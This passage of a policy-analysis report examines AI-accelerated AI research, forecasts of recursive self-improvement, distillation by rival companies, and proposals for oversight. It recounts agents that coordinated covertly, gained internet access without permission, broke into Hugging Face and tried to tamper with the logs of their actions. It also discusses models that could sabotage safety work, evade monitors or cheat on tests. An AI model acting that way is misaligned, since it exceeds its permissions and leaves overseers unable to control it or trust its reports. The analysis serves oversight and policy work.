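However, the 1.88 in the system card is the total acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's view is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a doubling could already have happened. The day after the release, the company disclosed in the filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* such an acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expects from future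 models.

### Outside measures of capability

Epoch AI's industry-wide index shows less acceleration than Anthropic's own. In Epoch AI's September data, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's measured rate of 14 a year since September 2024. At the 4.5 points per doubling of training compute used in the previous section, 14 points a year is equivalent to increasing compute about ninefold every year. This is very fast, but there is little sign that the best public models have started improving twice as fast.

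Both trends could be right if Anthropic was catching up, a possibility that Mowshowitz raises. A company that starts 14 points behind the leader and catches up a year later gains 28 points while the leader gains 14. Its progress has doubled, but the frontier is moving no faster than before. Unreleased models could also explain the difference, since Anthropic's data includes them and Epoch AI's does not. A longer data series for several companies, including internal models, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

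METR's time horizons are a natural second measure, but they don't work for the period that matters most. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest METR's current tasks can measure, and it considers higher values unreliable. A model with a 20-hour horizon could therefore be hard to tell apart from one with a 60-hour horizon.

AI agents have done better at reproducing published research than at producing their own. Anthropic describes a benchmark that gives an AI system the materials behind a published paper and asks it to rerun everything. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less defined task. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received research questions from two unpublished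 papers and had to produce their own results. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and an author may judge someone else's attempt at the same question harshly. But automatic scoring doesn't test whether experts would reject the work. Newer models may do better. METR relays Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of an internal benchmark whose tasks each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. Having the original researchers judge those solutions too would be informative.

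None of these measures counts how many examples a model needs to learn something new. Most of the evidence for better learning is still about learning within a task, as in *EdgeBench*.

### Forecasts of different events

People who agree about all these numbers can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, because they define it differently. It is under way in the broad sense that OpenAI's November report uses, but not in the fully autonomous sense that The Indian Express uses. OpenAI said in September that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision, falls between the two definitions.

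The same problem affects forecasts. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). The FRI figures below come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
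| Kokotajlo, in 2025 | AI automates AI research, then solves continual learning | None | End of 2028 |
| FRI's experts | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI's superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |

FRI's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Combined with the median date, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though survey medians don't multiply exactly.

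Views on transfer can explain part of the gap. FRI's definition covers *every* occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one. If training in one field helps little in others, AI could automate AI research in 2028 and still take many years to become an excellent auditor or hospital manager. Someone who held this view could accept both medians. Views on sample efficiency also matter. If each occupation requires many new examples, progress depends on how fast people can gather them. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find a better way of learning, which would remove the delay.

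Expectations about diminishing returns matter more in longer forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to 160 hours, or one working month, between April and June 2027. Ten doublings from 16 hours would bring it to about eight working years.

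| Time needed for ten doublings if the first takes 4.25 months | |
| --- | --- |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 2.3 years |
| All take the same time | 3.5 years |
| Each takes 20% more time than the last | 9.2 years |

A forecaster who expects research to get harder could therefore accept the recent trend and still give a much later date. Two experts may give the same year for opposite reasons, so published medians alone do not show whether FRI's respondents reason this way, expect poor transfer, or doubt that benchmark scores mean much outside benchmarks.

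The survey is also somewhat out of date. FRI ran it in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. People closer to the field have also underestimated it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is below METR's central estimate, even after the adjustment for AI's share.

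Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that nothing slows progress. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but has no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

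## Why the speed of compounding matters for safety

Faster AI progress would bring its benefits sooner, but finding and correcting faults may not speed up as much. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion would make developers go fastest when the most extreme risks emerge, which is when they most need to go slowly. Faster progress would also leave people less time to notice and respond to almost any problem, whether job losses, cyberattacks or a model that deceives its developers.

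### A six-month review

Suppose a developer takes six months to build each generation of its model and six months to review it for safety. The review of one model ends just as the next is ready, so the developer can use what it learned before releasing the new one. If building becomes ten times as fast but a review still takes six months, the developer will have built ten more generations by the time the review ends.

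A real acceleration would probably build up gradually. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how quickly this could happen once AI does all AI research. They average historical estimates from three areas of AI research and find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. In the table, each doubling counts as one model generation, and the first takes six months.

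| Review period (months) | 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New generations completed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Time taken by the last of them (months) | 6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The first two reviews look much the same, although progress is already accelerating. If a government noticed the change at month 12 and took a year to pass a law, nine more generations would appear in the meantime.

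The calculation ignores shortages of computing power or data. The historical estimates are also uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow down. But a milder acceleration may already have happened. If METR's estimate is right, a six-month review at Anthropic now covers about as much progress on well-defined tasks as a year did before October 2025.

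A late review matters more when each model helps build the next. A model with a hidden tendency to sabotage safety experiments could write code, generate training data and grade answers for several successors before anyone found out. Filtering the data it generates might not be enough, since subliminal learning can pass on some traits through text that seems unrelated to them.

Developers could also use AI to speed up the review. Suppose four of the six months are spent on tests that AI can run ten times as fast, and the other two on people interpreting the results and deciding what to do. The review would then take 2.4 months, but a developer working ten times as fast would still complete four generations in that time.

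Some defences are even harder to speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where most of the work on both sides is digital.

### Skill at research without good judgement

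AI could become excellent at research while its judgement lags behind. Computers can check many results in algorithms research, but it is much harder to score whether a system knows when to ask for permission or distrust a surprising result.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates this combination. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan, Winter and colleagues recount that agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The attack took considerable skill, and better scores on the same tests would not have made the agents more likely to respect their limits.

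Uneven progress could also help. If AI became superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at most other things, society would have more time to respond to the rest.

Safety research may lag behind capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that AI may speed it up less because safety is harder to measure. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of a model's 100 deceptive acts, and after researchers retrain the model, it catches only 20. The model may now commit only 25, with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or it may still commit 100 but hide them better. An automated researcher whose only goal was to lower the number caught could easily produce the second result. Capability experiments are less prone to this problem, although models can cheat on those tests too.

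### Whether AI can speed up safety research too

OpenAI proposes using each generation of models to make the next one safer and easier to control. According to Arab48's *"أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the company also says safety research must keep pace with rapid growth in capability.

There is some evidence that this can work. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an April 2026 experiment in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions than human experts to the safety research problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This is probably among the easier safety problems to automate, because researchers can score solutions automatically.

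Automation could make oversight easier in other ways. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed logs, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human staff. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time checking the AI's work, but they could also spend it making models more capable.

In OpenAI's staff interviews, researchers reported that AI contributed to ideas in pretraining but not in safety monitoring, which is a small hint that the benefits are uneven.

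How much AI helps safety research has to be weighed against how much it helps capability research. If safety research becomes twice as fast and capability research three times as fast, safety researchers will get twice as much done each year but only two-thirds as much per model generation.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A careful developer also has to consider how soon less careful ones will have the same capabilities. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was about three to six months behind.

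Followers would partly catch up without copying anyone's outputs. Chan, Winter and colleagues use an estimate that better software halves the training compute needed for a given capability every 4.5 months. At that rate, after four months, a follower that knew the new methods could match the leader's original model with about 54% of the compute.

Distillation could make this even faster. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives the figures for each company. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a later accusation against Alibaba.

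| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |

In September, three US security agencies accused these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

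None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied similar US accusations that spring and said that China takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them because distillation on this scale takes advanced chips, as Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

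Even if every accusation is true, nobody has shown how much the copying helped, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure it. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but a few thousand specialist answers were enough to improve Li and colleagues' students. Rivals usually see a model's words but not its probabilities, and copying words alone worked far better for Li and colleagues than for Liang and colleagues. DeepSeek reportedly used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, and such grades could serve as rewards for training a model on its own attempts.

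### Catching up and moving the frontier

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower needs another source of improvement to get ahead. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, as a company that relied on the leader for its next gain would. Rapid progress among followers is therefore weak evidence that overall AI progress is compounding, although a company that saves money by copying could spend it on original research.

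The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. If the leader progressed ten times as fast, the same lag would equal 47 points, almost three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Followers might then struggle to stay only four months behind, especially if the leader kept its best models for internal use, so that rivals could not query them.

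For now, the short lag limits how long one company can usefully pause by itself to fix a problem, because after about four months its rivals are likely to have comparable models. Anthropic also warns that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A rival that collects only Claude's answers about coding does not collect its refusals to help with weapons, so the rival would have to train its own safeguards. On the other hand, Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the spread of capability could help prevent one company or government from becoming too powerful.

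### Proposals for oversight

Researchers who want governments to prepare for an acceleration mostly start with measurement, because outsiders know little about what happens inside AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues focus on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. These include how often monitoring catches an AI system instructed to sabotage research, how many defects remain in AI-generated work, what AI may do without human approval, and whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams.

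They recommend using the metrics together because a single one can mislead. Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 code changes a week, 20 of them (2%) contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of those faults. AI then raises the number of changes to 5,000 a week and halves the fault rate to 1%, but reviewers have less time for each change and catch only half of the 50 faults. Each change is now less likely to contain a fault, but the number of faults that get through each week has risen from 4 to 25.

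Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, also stress the lack of data. Companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. No company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But the researchers already consider internal AI agents a security problem, because the agents have insider access to code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later models. The researchers favour policies that would work well across a range of possible futures, so that governments could act before the forecasting debate is settled.

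The broadest proposals come from Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. A company could use such a workforce without releasing a new model, so rules that apply only at release would not cover it.

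They therefore ask policymakers to consider three kinds of measures:

- Companies would report on their automated research, including how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. This would supply some of the numbers that the economic calibrations lack. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally.
- Governments would prepare ways to slow automated research, such as limits on how much capability may rise in a given period, or procedures for pausing particular work in data centres. They would also develop ways to verify international agreements.
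- Governments would write emergency plans, run war games and strengthen defences against biological attacks before an acceleration began.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the case for measurement is incomplete because nobody has said what values of the metrics should lead to action. Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar figures but have not proposed levels at which they would limit automation. Anthropic does have a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, but the dispute over whether it had crossed that threshold shows that choosing a number is not enough to solve the problem.

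### The case against early restrictions

Slowing AI research would delay medical treatments and other benefits, and the delay would achieve nothing if no dangerous acceleration was coming. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that delay has drawbacks. They also warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, argues that the debate confuses using AI to improve AI with letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. People have long done the first, which the author considers normal. The author thinks the second is a bad idea and supports laws against it, but fears that policies aimed at it will also restrict the first and harm biomedicine, economic growth and national security. The distinction is useful for writing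 laws, but it does not answer the warning-time argument, because a review can fall seven generations behind even if people approve every step.

Other critics question the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that when Anthropic redacted METR's report, it was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company preparing such a sale could benefit from appearing to improve quickly. This is a reason to be cautious about the figure but not to dismiss it, since METR saw the evidence and made its own estimate.

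One can also accept the figure and draw a calmer conclusion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a view in which researchers are simply using better tools for work that people still direct. METR's finding that AI still works mainly as an assistant at Anthropic partly supports this view. But according to The Indian Express, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

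Even an intelligence explosion might change the world slowly, because a superhuman system would still have to wait for experiments, suppliers and regulators, and businesses could take years to adopt it. Some effects, such as job losses, are therefore likely to come well after the capabilities that cause them. Harm that starts inside AI companies could come sooner, and slow institutions would also be slow to respond to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them.

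Some researchers look for measures that would be worthwhile either way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disasters whatever course AI takes, instead of restricting its pace. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides. They want policies that have little downside even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous, such as better reporting and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre. If research later crossed an agreed danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest projects to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

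This approach fits the review example fairly well. Reporting systems and testing teams take time to build, so a government that waited for the third review would probably get them too late. Limits on research are more burdensome and could wait for stronger evidence, but only if governments had already decided what evidence was enough and could act on it within weeks.
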